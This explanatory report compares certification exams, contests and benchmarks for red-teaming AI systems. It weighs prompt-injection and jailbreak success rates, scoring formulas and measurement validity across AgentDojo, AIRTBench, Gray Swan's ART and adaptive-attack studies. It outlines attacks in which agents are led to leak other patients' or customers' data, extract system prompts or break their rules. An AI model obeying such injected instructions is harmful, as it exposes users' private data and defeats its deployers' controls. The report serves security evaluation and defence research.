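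A draft of the *Standards for the Accreditation of Certification Programs* (2021) from the National Commission for Certifying Agencies, a US accreditation body, requires accredited programmes to publish each year how many candidates they examined, how many passed and failed, and how many people hold the certificate. It allows them to keep the exam questions secret.

The official pages for the four exams include none of these figures. The standards apply only to programmes that want accreditation, and neither OSAI nor COAE has been available for a full year. Still, without a pass rate, an employer cannot tell whether most candidates fail an exam or very few do. The employer would also need some information about the candidates to interpret the rate, because a high pass rate can result from an easy exam or well-prepared candidates.

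The issuers also do not publish how often their markers agree, which matters most when a report can cancel the points for a flag. An issuer could measure this by having two people mark the same reports independently and comparing their results. For an older exam, Hack The Box says that one of its instructors evaluates the report and awards the certificate if it meets "certain quality requirements". OffSec's *What is an Appeal?* gives candidates 30 days to challenge a decision, and OffSec reviews other candidates' scores if a successful appeal affects them. Appeals can correct individual mistakes, but they cannot show how consistent the marking is, because a candidate who wrongly passed has no reason to appeal.

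EC-Council gives the fullest account of how it tries out exams before launch. According to its *Exam Development Procedure & Item Challenge*, experts identify the tasks a job involves and write questions about them. Volunteers then take a beta exam, and EC-Council analyses how difficult each question is and how well it separates stronger candidates from weaker ones. Experts who did not write the questions rate them to set the passing score. This general procedure is sound, but EC-Council has published no results from it for COASP, and its *Beta Testing Terms and Conditions* make its calculations and analyses confidential. EC-Council also says its beta testers generally hold the certificate already, which cannot be true of the first testers of a new one.

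OffSec let some customers use the OSAI course early and comment on it, according to a customer story it published. It has published no comparable account of a trial of the exam machines, and the COAE and AIRTP+ pages do not describe any trial.

All four companies sell training as well as certificates, so they have a commercial interest in how employers see the exams. OffSec's course page says OSAI demonstrates practical expertise, and Hack The Box promises that COAE "separates the curious from the experts". The tasks in both exams resemble professional work, which is a good reason to think the exams are relevant, but neither company offers data showing that certificate holders do better at work than other testers. EC-Council calls COASP the only credential built for offensive AI security work, although OSAI and COAE are for the same kind of work. Learn Prompting invites buyers of *AI Red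 Teaming* to tell recruiters that they are in the "top 1%" of experts, but supporting that figure would require ranking all experts, including those who never took the exam.

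## Which skills do practical exercises test that a fixed benchmark does not?

AgentDojo's attack texts were written in advance. A test run shows whether those texts work on a particular model, but nobody has to study the target or decide what to try next. Contestants and exam candidates have to do both. Some benchmarks also require this, such as AIRTBench, in which AI agents work on contest challenges. But many security benchmarks consist of prepared attacks or multiple-choice questions, and practical exercises test at least six skills that these do not.

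### Six skills

Organisers often withhold details of the target, so attackers have to find out how it works. SaTML had a reconnaissance phase for this purpose, and an OSAI candidate has to work out which machines have no weakness. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that suggests how much this skill matters in ordinary software security. GPT-4 attacked 15 flaws that had become public after its training, and succeeded 87 per cent of the time with a description of the flaw and 7 per cent without one.

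When an exercise allows repeated attempts, attackers can also revise an approach that has failed. In LLMail-Inject, for example, contestants had to interpret the feedback on each attempt, because an email that the detector catches needs a different change from one that the assistant reads and ignores. The prepared attacks in a fixed benchmark do not change in response to results. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI agent that sometimes identified another weakness after its first approach had failed, but wrote about irrelevant matters, such as the significance of CTF contests, instead of trying to exploit it.

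Some targets can be broken only over a long conversation, in which the attacker has to remember what each reply revealed and keep to a plan. At SaTML, attacks succeeded about three times as often in chats with four or more attacker messages as in chats with one. AI agents struggle with long tasks partly because old output accumulates and their reasoning gets worse. In D-CIPHER, a system described by He and colleagues, one model plans and others carry out the steps. Without the planner, the share of contest tasks the system solved fell from 19 to 14 per cent.

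Other tasks require an attacker to combine weaknesses. Suppose the telephone company's chatbot can be talked into revealing another customer's account number, and its billing tool shows the bill for any account number it receives. Each flaw may look minor alone, but together they expose every customer's bills. A long chain is also harder to complete than its separate steps suggest. A tester with an 80 per cent chance of success at each of six independent steps has a

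0.8⁶ ≈ 26 per cent

chance of completing all six. He and colleagues report a similar pattern in PentestEval, a benchmark that divides a penetration test (an authorised attack on a company's systems) into six stages. AI agents scored an average of 0.41 out of 1 on the separate stages, but fully autonomous agents completed fewer than 6 per cent of whole tests.

When queries or time are limited, attackers must judge whether another attempt is worth making. At SaTML, they had to decide whether to use a guess or open another chat. In a 24-hour exam, they have to decide when to leave one machine and try another. Real attackers face limits too, because a company may lock out a user who sends too many suspicious messages.

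The last skill is explaining a finding to others. Only exams that require a written report measure it, and most contests, like benchmarks, do not.

### Knowledge and performance

A written test could replace a practical one if knowing how attacks work were enough to carry them out. Ji and colleagues built a benchmark, CTFKnow, to measure this knowledge on its own. They collected 1,084 published solutions to contest tasks and used GPT-4 to extract 1,996 pieces of technical knowledge from them. They turned each piece into a multiple-choice question and an open question with nearly the same wording.

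GPT-4o answered 87.83 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly but 50.70 per cent of the open ones. Five students who play in CTF contests answered a sample of the questions and scored 63.33 per cent on the multiple-choice ones and 32.66 per cent on the open ones. Part of the drop is expected, because people and models can recognise or guess the answer to a multiple-choice question.

For the practical tasks the researchers mainly used a similar model, GPT-4 Turbo, which had scored 85.87 and 51.90 per cent on the questions. With a basic set of tools, an agent solved 39 of 100 tasks from picoCTF, an educational contest. It identified the weakness in another nine but did not obtain the flag.

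The difference between 86 per cent and 39 per cent does not measure missing skill alone, because the questions and tasks were different and records of earlier runs show that many agents failed for lack of a software library or specialist tool. Ji and colleagues then tried giving the agent better tools, which alone raised its result to 59 tasks, and hints retrieved from past solutions, which alone raised it to 61. With both, it solved 73. The hints helped even though the model already did well on knowledge questions, so part of its difficulty seems to have been recalling relevant facts when it needed them.

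These were ordinary security tasks, such as breaking encryption or analysing a program, and the models are now old. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025), a more recent direct comparison, also found a large gap. Leading models scored about 70 per cent on knowledge tests, 20 to 40 per cent in attack-and-defence exercises and 22 per cent on tasks involving robots. Attack-and-defence results could vary by a factor of up to 2.6 depending on how well the model suited its harness, the code and tools through which an agent works. The researchers work for Alias Robotics, which has its own security agent for such work, so they have an interest in the subject.

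*The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) reviews several benchmarks and finds that adding a harness to a model made more difference than moving to the next generation of models. A practical score therefore measures the model and its harness together, whereas a model can answer multiple-choice questions without tools.

Newer models have made the gap much smaller on some tasks. CVE-Bench contains 40 real flaws in web applications, and the best agent in its original 2025 results exploited at most 12.5 per cent of them. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists a CVE-Bench score of 93 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But on ExploitGym, which includes flaws in browsers and operating systems, the same model scored 25 per cent with two hours per task and 35 per cent with six.

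Scores on knowledge tests show a similar spread. *CyberCertBench* (2026) reports that leading models get perfect or nearly perfect scores on some general security tests but do far worse on a specialised standard for industrial systems. Those general tests can no longer separate the best models. None of these results shows how large the gap is for LLM applications today, because the tasks involve other kinds of software.

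### Where contestants stall

*Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analysed the records of a ten-day contest in attacking LLM applications, which HackerOne and Hack The Box ran in September 2025. Of 504 registered contestants, 217 solved at least one of the 11 challenges. Most of these had little trouble getting started: 213 solved the introductory challenge, and the median time from opening a first challenge to solving one was about 19 minutes.

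The final challenge was much harder. Contestants had to bypass a company's access rules in several steps and extract private performance reviews. Only 74 succeeded, and 73 of them were among the 124 contestants who solved at least ten challenges in total. Of the 93 who solved fewer than ten, 47 never opened the final challenge, 45 opened it without solving it and one solved it.

This comparison exaggerates the difference between the two groups, because solving the final challenge itself counts towards the ten. The same records allow a fairer comparison. Seventy-two contestants solved all 11 challenges, and another 51 solved every challenge except the final one. All 123 had therefore mastered the simpler tasks, but

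51 ÷ 123 ≈ 41 per cent

of them did not solve the one that required several linked steps.

Bozdemir and colleagues conclude that basic skills are widespread but the ability to carry out complex attacks is rare. The figures fit that conclusion, but only one challenge required multiple steps, and it may have been harder for other reasons. The records contain launches and solves but not the contestants' messages, so they cannot show whether someone who stalled had misunderstood the target, failed to revise an approach or run out of time. The 47 contestants who never opened the final challenge may have had the skill to solve it.

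The researchers also report that contestants did better at manipulating an application's output than at extracting data, with average success rates of 82.5 and 74.6 per cent. Much of this difference comes from the final challenge, which the researchers counted as data extraction. The average for the other eight extraction challenges is about 80 per cent. Because there were only two output challenges, this is weak evidence that the two kinds of task require different skills.

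### Fixed and adaptive attacks

The ability to revise an attack matters for testing defences as well as people. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. The defences included extra instructions to the model, special training, filters and hidden checks. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12.

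For each defence, the researchers chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to succeed and gave it plenty of computing power. They also held a contest with more than 500 participants, $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges that used tasks from AgentDojo. The participants, who could watch how the agent responded before trying again, beat every challenge.

In 29 scenarios, the researchers could compare people with an automated search that revised its own attacks. The fixed attack from AgentDojo succeeded in none of them. The search succeeded in 69 per cent, using up to 800 queries per scenario, and the participants together succeeded in all 29. The participants did so well largely because hundreds of people could try a scenario that the search attempted only once. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75 per cent, and the other two did worse than the search.

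The study is strong evidence that good results against fixed attacks do not show that a defence is secure. It is much less informative about how often real attackers would succeed, because Nasr and colleagues tested whether a defence could be broken rather than how much effort it would take. They also left out defences that settle the agent's plan before it reads untrusted data, since most of the selected attacks could not have worked against those defences.

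*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences, including some of this kind, with five models, and gave the attacker less help. The automated attacker learned only whether an attempt had succeeded, and had six rounds to improve its attack. PIGuard, a filter for injected text, had stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, but the adaptive attacks succeeded in 28.0 per cent of cases. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate rose only from 0 to 4.6 per cent. Nasr and colleagues had reached 71 per cent against the same filter with Gemini 2.5 Pro, so an adaptive success rate depends heavily on the attacker and the model as well as the defence.

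Three defences that restrict what an agent can do, Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, kept attack success at or below 11 per cent for every type of user request. However, defences often made agents complete fewer ordinary tasks. DRIFT reduced the share that GPT-4o-mini completed by 18 percentage points. Against a few weak defences, the adaptive attacks did worse than the fixed one, because the researchers required every new attack to differ from the texts it started from.

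A fixed attack can also become useless as models improve. In the *AutoDojo* tests, it succeeded in 0.3 per cent of cases against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so almost any defence added to that model would appear to work. Nasr and colleagues found the same problem with GPT-5 Mini. The fixed attack never succeeded against the undefended model, whereas their adaptive search succeeded in 75 per cent of cases.

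A failed adaptive attack does not prove security either, because a more capable attacker might have succeeded. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a way of training models to resist prompt injection, describes a test in which an automated adaptive attacker had no successes to learn from in most configurations. The paper does not count this as evidence that the defence is robust, and limits its claims to fixed attacks.

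### What a fixed benchmark does better

Contestants choose what to try, which can leave large gaps in the results, as happened at SaTML. A benchmark runs every case, including dull ones that offer no prize, so it tests unusual combinations of user task and attack as much as obvious ones.

Covering tasks evenly also makes it possible to find patterns. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's user tasks by how much each request left for the agent to find in outside content. With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, the fixed attack succeeded in 87.5 per cent of cases where the user had not specified the action at all. In the two groups with more precise requests, the rates were 63.9 and 43.3 per cent. The telephone company could use such a result to decide which customer requests need the most protection. In a contest, a similar difference might only reflect how much time contestants had spent on each kind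 of request.

Fixed tests are also cheaper to repeat. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) ran fixed attacks on 420 cases but adaptive attacks on only 40, because running them on all 420 would have cost too much. Against some defences, fixed attacks rarely succeeded but adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50 per cent of the time. However, the 40 cases were chosen because they were vulnerable, so the difference between the two rates is not an exact measure of how much adaptation added.

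Another advantage is that every system faces the same test. *PIArena* (2026) provides a platform for running the same attacks against different defences, which makes the results easier to compare than figures from separate papers. The comparison still applies only to the cases in the test. Defences that did well on one benchmark often did badly on another, so adding more similar cases does not make up for a lack of variety.

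The same cases can also show when a defence has become worse. Suppose the telephone company runs 600 cases before and after it changes its system prompt, and the number of successful attacks rises from 12 to 30. The company can check whether the cases that newly failed have something in common, such as a particular database tool. It should repeat the run in case the difference is due to chance, which it can do overnight. A second contest would bring different attackers, or the same ones with more experience, so a rise in successful attacks might reflect their skill rather than the new system prompt.

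A fixed benchmark is useful as a minimum test. A defence that fails against old, public attacks has a weakness that needs attention, but passing is only weak evidence that it would withstand a new attack.

The contest in *The Attacker Moves Second* shows why contest results are hard to use for the same purpose. Nasr and colleagues set each task both with and without a defence. In one task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3 per cent of submissions succeeded against the undefended agent and 23.8 per cent against the agent with PromptGuard, a filter meant to detect injected text. The filter probably did not make the agent so much easier to attack. Different people may have attempted the two versions, or contestants may have used what they learned on one version to attack the other.

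## What changes when contest challenges become a benchmark?

Researchers can turn contest challenges into a benchmark by having AI agents attempt them with the same targets, tools and limits, which makes the results comparable. The agents still have to study the target and revise their attacks, as contestants do. Dreadnode, a security company, built such a benchmark from challenges on Crucible, its online platform where people practise attacking AI systems. *AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) describes how 12 language models performed on 70 of these challenges.

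### AIRTBench

Like a human player, an agent starts with a description of the goal and a notebook of starter code. It writes Python code, which the harness runs on a machine connected to the internet, and reads the output before deciding what to do next. Its code can send messages to the target and submit flags to Crucible's server. A run ends when the server accepts a flag or the agent has taken 100 steps. The agent cannot give up earlier, so AIRTBench does not test whether it can tell when an attack is no longer worth pursuing.

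A model may act differently each time it faces the same challenge, so each model got ten runs per challenge, or 700 in total. Only GPT-4.5, which OpenAI withdrew during the study, got fewer, at about five per challenge.

Twenty of the 70 challenges are plain prompt injection. Five more involve prompt injection against applications that look up outside information before answering, and another three require the agent to extract a system prompt. These 28 challenges are the closest to the contests on LLM applications. The other 42 test broader skills in attacking machine-learning systems. They include 14 data analysis exercises and 12 in which the agent has to make a model misclassify an image, a sound or a data record.

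The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 43 of the 70 challenges (61.4 per cent) at least once and succeeded in 328 of its 700 runs (46.9 per cent). The table gives both measures for eight of the models, along with two problems that affected their scores.

| Model | Challenges solved at least once | Successful runs | Runs with a malformed tool call | Runs that hit a rate limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
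| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43 of 70 | 46.9% | 6.4% | 16.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39 of 70 | 34.3% | 30.3% | 38.1% |
| GPT-4.5 | 34 of 70 | 36.9% | 3.0% | 33.3% |
| o3-mini | 33 of 70 | 28.4% | 2.9% | 15.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 of 70 | 26.4% | 53.9% | 36.7% |
| Llama 4 17B | 7 of 70 | 1.0% | 40.3% | 4.1% |
| Qwen 32B | 2 of 70 | 0.6% | 99.6% | 12.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 of 70 | 0.0% | 18.4% | 2.1% |

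### Solved once in ten tries

Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 22 challenges in all ten runs, 21 in only some runs and 27 in none. The 61.4 per cent is the share of challenges it solved at least once, so each of the 21 counts as a full success, including four that it solved only once. The 46.9 per cent is the share of all runs that succeeded.

Even an unreliable agent has a good chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. If it has a 10 per cent chance in each run, and the runs are independent, its chance of at least one success is

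1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 per cent.

Llama 4 17B is an extreme case. It solved seven challenges, each exactly once, so it scores 10 per cent on the first measure and 1 per cent on the second.

Which measure is more useful depends on the consequences of a failed run. Suppose the telephone company's security team leaves an agent to attack a test copy of the chatbot overnight. Nine failed runs use up only computing time, and one captured flag reveals a weakness, so the team mainly wants to know whether the agent ever succeeds. If the company locks out a real attacker after one suspicious session, the success rate per run is a better measure of the danger.

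The number of challenges a model solves at least once also depends on how many runs it gets. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved five more challenges than GPT-4.5, but GPT-4.5 succeeded in a larger share of its runs. GPT-4.5 had about half as many runs, so it had fewer chances to solve a difficult challenge.

### Results by type of challenge

Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 62 per cent of its runs on plain prompt injection and 60 per cent on applications that look up outside information. It did worse at data analysis (34 per cent) and at breaking into the systems around a model (26 per cent). Its success rate was 55 per cent on the 28 challenges closest to LLM applications and 41 per cent on the other 42. The same agent would therefore have scored higher overall if Dreadnode had included more prompt injection.

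Dawson and colleagues give an average success rate of 49 per cent for prompt injection "across all models", but their detailed results give that average only for the six best models, and about 31 per cent for all 12. Extracting a system prompt was far harder. The 12 models together succeeded in only two of more than 330 runs, although Dreadnode rates all three of these challenges as easy.

Some categories contain too few challenges to support a conclusion. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a perfect score for data poisoning, but that category has only one challenge. The model's ten successes show that it can solve that challenge reliably, but they provide very little evidence about how it would handle other kinds of data poisoning.

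These scores are now mainly of historical interest. AI agents have become much better at hacking since 2025, as their progress on CVE-Bench shows. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford University that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". Irregular, a testing lab that works with OpenAI and Anthropic, released a new benchmark in June 2026 with harder goals, such as reaching a restricted network.

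### How the harness affects the score

An agent on AIRTBench must place code between an opening and a closing tag to run it. If the tags do not match, the code may not run, however good the attack is. Qwen 32B made this kind of formatting error in 99.6 per cent of its runs, and o3-mini in 2.9 per cent. Qwen's four successes in 700 runs are therefore poor evidence of its ability to attack AI systems.

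An error did not always ruin a run. Gemini 2.5 Flash made errors in more than half of its runs but succeeded almost as often as o3-mini. Llama 3.3 70B made far fewer errors but never captured a flag.

Dawson and colleagues calculate that a 10 per cent reduction in these formatting errors was associated with a 12.3 per cent increase in correct flags. Better formatting may not have produced the extra flags, because weaker models may be worse at both formatting and attacking. A fairer test would be to run the same model twice, with the harness repairing mismatched tags in only one run. The researchers suggest adding such repairs, and say they designed their harness as a baseline rather than to get the highest possible scores.

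Crucible also limits how quickly an agent can send requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro hit this limit in 38.1 per cent of its runs and received an average of about 20 error messages per run. Claude 3.7 Sonnet hit it in 16.4 per cent and received an average of about four. Dawson and colleagues defend the limit as realistic, since real services also have rate limits and a good attacker plans around them. But the limit makes the gap between the two models harder to interpret. Gemini might have captured more flags on a platform with a higher limit. A customer whose own service has strict limits might still prefer the score measured under Crucible's limit.

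The 100-step limit probably mattered less. Successful runs contained an average of 19 messages and unsuccessful ones 186, so most agents that found a flag did so early. Making the agents continue was expensive, however, and one failed run cost $133.35.

### From a live contest to recorded attacks

AIRTBench keeps the targets fixed and lets each agent choose its own attacks. Researchers can also record attacks that worked in a contest and replay them against other models. In a benchmark of replayed attacks, the model is the target, so a high attack success rate is a bad result.

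*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that Gray Swan built from a contest it held between 8 March and 6 April 2025. Nearly 2,000 participants attacked agents built on 22 language models in 44 simulated workplaces. In one, the agent was a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and the participant had to obtain another patient's data. Gray Swan hid the models' names and offered $171,800 in prizes. AI judges first decided whether an attack had worked, and human experts from government AI institutes could review appeals.

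Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Indirect injections succeeded 27.1 per cent of the time, compared with 5.7 per cent for direct ones. The most robust model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning, which attackers broke in 1.47 per cent of chats, according to Gray Swan.

To build the Agent Red Teaming benchmark (ART), the researchers checked the successful attacks again with a stricter AI judge. They then took up to five attacks for each combination of scenario and model, which allows a maximum of

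44 × 22 × 5 = 4,840 attacks.

The final set has 4,700 attacks. The researchers replayed them against 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. With one attack per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20 to 60 per cent of scenarios. With ten attacks per scenario, most models broke their rules in nearly all scenarios.

These rates are much higher than the contest's partly because the researchers had discarded more than 1.7 million failed attempts. They also counted a scenario as broken if any of the ten attacks worked, whereas each chat counted separately in the contest figure. The contest is therefore a better measure of how much work attackers needed, while ART measures what a new attacker could do with attacks that had already worked.

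### What replaying attacks leaves out

Attacks recorded in a contest do not adapt to the target, just like AgentDojo's prepared attacks. In the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, ART's lead author warns that benchmarks with such fixed attacks create a false sense of security. ART has the same weakness, and its designers planned to update it through further contests.

Some recorded attacks do not even work reliably on the model they originally broke. After Gray Swan's later contest, Dziemian and colleagues tested this with 2,679 successful attacks. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half of the attacks that had broken a model worked on it again, but many of the others failed. A recorded attack is therefore evidence that the attack can work, but measuring how often it works requires repeated runs.

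A set of recorded attacks also depends on which models the contestants broke. Only 44 of the 2,679 attacks were recorded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in that contest, because few attacks on it succeeded. Those 44 worked on every other model at rates of 44 to 81 per cent. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, never worked on Opus 4.5. If a new model is as robust as Opus 4.5, most of the set has little chance of breaking it, so a low success rate may be due more to the weakness of the old attacks than to the new model's robustness.

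The original targets are also at a disadvantage, because contestants tailored attacks to them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 therefore leaves out models that contestants had recently attacked. This removes one unfair comparison, but all the remaining models face attacks written for other models. Gray Swan also gave each AI company the data from attacks on its own models to help it build stronger ones. A new model trained on that data may resist these attacks better than new ones.

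Recorded attacks now succeed far less often. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's results, reports that Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's model of April 2026, followed ART's injected instructions in 0.1 per cent of single attempts and almost never did so even after 100 attempts. That version of ART had only 19 scenarios, so the result is not directly comparable with those of 2025.

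Anthropic's September 2026 results come from a newer Gray Swan benchmark with 1,804 attacks, chosen because they worked on many models. Against Fable 5.1, 0.1 per cent of single attacks succeeded. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0 per cent chance of success, compared with 9.2 per cent against the best model from another company and 24 to 53 per cent against most others.

The same document shows how much results can change with a stronger attacker. In coding tasks, 15 recorded attacks had a 0.3 per cent chance of breaking Fable 5.1. Gray Swan also tested the model with Shade, an automated attacker it had trained against earlier Claude models on the 40 coding scenarios in the test. Given 200 attempts at each scenario, Shade succeeded at least once in 31, and an improved version did so in 38. The difference between the recorded attacks and Shade does not measure the effect of adaptation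 alone, because Shade also had more attempts and different scenarios. Anthropic considers this attacker more powerful than a real one is likely to be.

Even these results do not describe Fable 5.1 alone, because a safety filter can send possible requests for hacking help to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the improved attacker, every successful attack involved a reply from the older model, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a success. Customers who use the whole system still face the risk, but researchers need to separate the two models' replies to compare them.

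New contests can keep a benchmark current. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from CAISI, the US government's centre for AI testing, recommends contests partly because leading models are increasingly robust to known attacks. But every update makes old and new scores harder to compare. Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks for the September results, so a change from an earlier score could be due to the changed test as well as the model.

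### When two attack success rates can be compared

An attack success rate is useful mainly for comparison, such as when the telephone company is choosing between two chatbots. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many such comparisons mean little. They treat a measured rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, much as a drug trial estimates how likely future patients are to survive. To define that probability, a tester has to state what counts as success, which goals the attacker might have, and what the attacker knows and can do.

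Two rates are comparable if they meet two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, which means the underlying probabilities are worth comparing. A drug trial would fail this condition if it compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one, however many patients took part. The second is measurement validity, which means each rate is an accurate estimate of its probability.

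The main example of incoherence comes from jailbreaking. Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89 per cent for their own method and 31 per cent for an older one on the same model. For their own method they generated 392 replies to each harmful request and used another program to pick the most promising one. For the older method they generated one reply. If a request has only a 1 per cent chance of working each time, its chance of working at least once in 392 tries is

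1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 98 per cent.

The higher rate may therefore reflect the extra tries more than a better method. To test the effect of repetition alone, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, without a jailbreak. The model complied at least once with 83 per cent of the requests. In an earlier study by Chu and colleagues, the best of 17 jailbreaks had reached 88 per cent on the same model with about 50 tries. The five-point difference is approximate because the two studies used different judges, but a new jailbreak needs to do better than simple repetition.

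Success rates calculated in different ways are not comparable. This applies to AIRTBench's 61.4 per cent for one agent and another agent's success rate per run, and to ART's results after ten attacks and the rate per chat in Gray Swan's 2025 contest. Even the averages for that one contest differ widely. Its 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts give a rate of about 3.4 per cent, but Zou and colleagues also report an overall average of 12.7 per cent. The difference could come from averaging the rates of separate scenarios, which counts a rarely attempted scenario as much as a popular one.

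Rates that count tries in the same way may still fail the second condition, for example because the test items were poorly chosen. Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80 per cent on two OpenAI models for prompts about forbidden political activity. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten prompts in this category and found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one case. Seven were borderline and two were harmless, so the high rates did not show that the models were unsafe.

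Another reason is that a judge may make different mistakes on different systems. The expected success rate is

(true rate × share of real successes the judge accepts) + (1 − true rate) × share of failures the judge wrongly accepts.

Suppose attacks on two chatbots really succeed half the time, and the judge is right in 80 per cent of cases for each. On the first chatbot, the judge counts 76 per cent of real successes and 16 per cent of failures as successes, which gives a measured success rate of 46 per cent. On the second, it counts 90 per cent of real successes and 30 per cent of failures, so the measured rate is 60 per cent and the second chatbot looks much less safe, although both are equally vulnerable.

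This happened in a study cited by Chouldechova and colleagues, who recommend measuring the judge's accuracy separately for each system. Two automated judges often mistook a safe type of reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely did so with other models. AIRTBench largely avoids the problem because a server checks the exact flag. ART relies on judgement. Gray Swan and Anthropic had to correct grading errors in it, according to the page *Gray Swan*, which is on the same site as the summary of the Mythos Preview results.

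This matters when the telephone company uses rates to choose between products, but not when it only wants to know whether its chatbot can leak a customer's address, because one confirmed leak answers that question. Mistakes in those rates often can't be corrected later unless the testers recorded every attempt in detail. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their own examples because the existing records were not enough.

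## How is difficulty turned into points?

AgentDojo and ART count every case equally, so an attack that takes an expert all day adds as much to the success rate as one that works immediately. Most contests and exams give more points for some targets than for others. The organisers may set the points themselves or base them on contestants' results, and they can check either method against records of how many people solved each challenge and how long they took.

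### Points set by the designer

OffSec fixed the points for its OSAI exam in advance. In the two attack chains, a machine with an AI weakness is worth 15 points and one with a traditional weakness is worth 10. The separate AI machine is worth 15 and the domain controller 5. A candidate needs 75 of the 100 points to pass.

The values add up to 100 only with four AI targets among the six chain machines:

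(4 × 15) + (2 × 10) + 15 + 5 = 100.

Together with the separate machine, the AI targets are worth 5 × 15 = 75 points, which is exactly the pass mark.

It also follows that nobody can pass by completing one chain. Even if all three of its machines were AI targets, the candidate would have

45 + 5 + 15 = 65 points

after adding the domain controller and the separate machine. She therefore has to break into the second chain as well. She can miss one AI target and still pass, but missing two would cost 30 points and leave her with at most 70. OffSec states none of these consequences. They are arithmetic from its published rules, and they assume that the candidate loses no points for her report.

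The points do not necessarily show which machines are harder. OffSec has published no figures on how many candidates break into each one, and it may have given AI targets more points because the certificate is about AI. The domain controller is worth the least, although an intruder who controls it can control accounts across the company. OffSec may have given it few points because both chains lead there, so a candidate who reaches it has already earned most of the points on that route.

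CSAW, a student-run security event, also relies on its organisers' judgement. Xi and colleagues report that the organisers of its LLM contest give each challenge a weight, and that a team gets credit only if its flag is correct. The organisers also judge entries on a 100-point scale that they revise every year, so the same score may mean different things in different years.

With fixed points, participants know what each target is worth before they start, and their scores don't depend on who else enters. But designers can badly misjudge difficulty, as HackAPrompt's organisers did.

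### Points set by other contestants

The SaTML organisers had little basis for judging 44 defences that other people had built, so they let the results decide. Debenedetti and colleagues give the score for breaking a defence as

score = (max(0, 1050 − 50 × chats) + early bonus) × 0.85ⁿ,

where "chats" is the number of scored chats the team opened with that defence and *n* is the number of teams that broke it. A team that needed one chat started from 1,000 points, and a team that needed 21 or more started from zero. The first team to break a defence normally got a bonus of 200 points, the second 100 and the third 50.

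In the organisers' example, two teams break the same defence. Team A is first and uses three chats, and team B is second and uses five:

team A: (1050 − 150 + 200) × 0.85² ≈ 795 points

team B: (1050 − 250 + 100) × 0.85² ≈ 650 points.

Team A's score keeps falling as more teams break the defence, even if team A has stopped playing.

| Teams that have broken the defence | Share of value left | Team A's score |
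|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 935 |
| 2 | 72% | 795 |
| 5 | 44% | 488 |
| 10 | 20% | 217 |

If all 35 successful teams in the contest had broken this defence, team A would have kept fewer than four points for the same attack.

The formula uses the number of teams that broke a defence but not the number that tried. Suppose three of the four teams that attack one defence break it, while ten of the 60 that attack another succeed. The first defence keeps 61 per cent of its value and the second only 20 per cent, even though a much larger share of attackers broke the first. This is a problem for SaTML's scores because teams left so many defences untried.

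Two other rules made the scores fairer. Teams in some time zones would have been asleep when the scored phase opened, so for the first few days the bonus for later teams shrank gradually instead of dropping to 100 or 50. If team B had broken the defence seven and a half hours after the start, its bonus would have been about 184 points and its score about 711. Teams could have two defences of their own and scored nothing for breaking them. The organisers added up each team's best 42 results out of 44 so that teams that had built defences were not at a disadvantage.

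Some organisers combine their own judgement with the contestants' results. EC-Council's *Challenge Scoring System* gives each challenge a starting value between 10 and 500 points, depending on its difficulty and category, and then reduces it as people solve it:

value = starting value − (starting value − minimum) × (solves ÷ decay)²,

where "decay" is the number of solves at which the challenge reaches its minimum value. Suppose a challenge starts at 500 points, with a minimum of 100 and a decay of 50. It is still worth 484 points after 10 solves and 400 after 25, but only 100 after 50. At SaTML, ten successful teams removed 80 per cent of a defence's value, whereas here ten solves remove 3 per cent. SaTML's formula thus makes large distinctions among targets that few people break, and EC-Council's makes them mainly among targets that many people solve.

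### Solve rates and solving times

Dreadnode labels each challenge on Crucible, the platform behind AIRTBench, as easy, medium or hard. Dawson and colleagues published records of how human users did on 27 of these challenges, so readers can check the designers' judgement against the results. The table shows six of the 27.

| Challenge | Label | Users | Users who solved it | Average time to solve (hours) |
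|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piece of Cake | Easy | 10 | 9 (90%) | 0.5 |
| Extractor | Easy | 768 | 212 (28%) | 18.7 |
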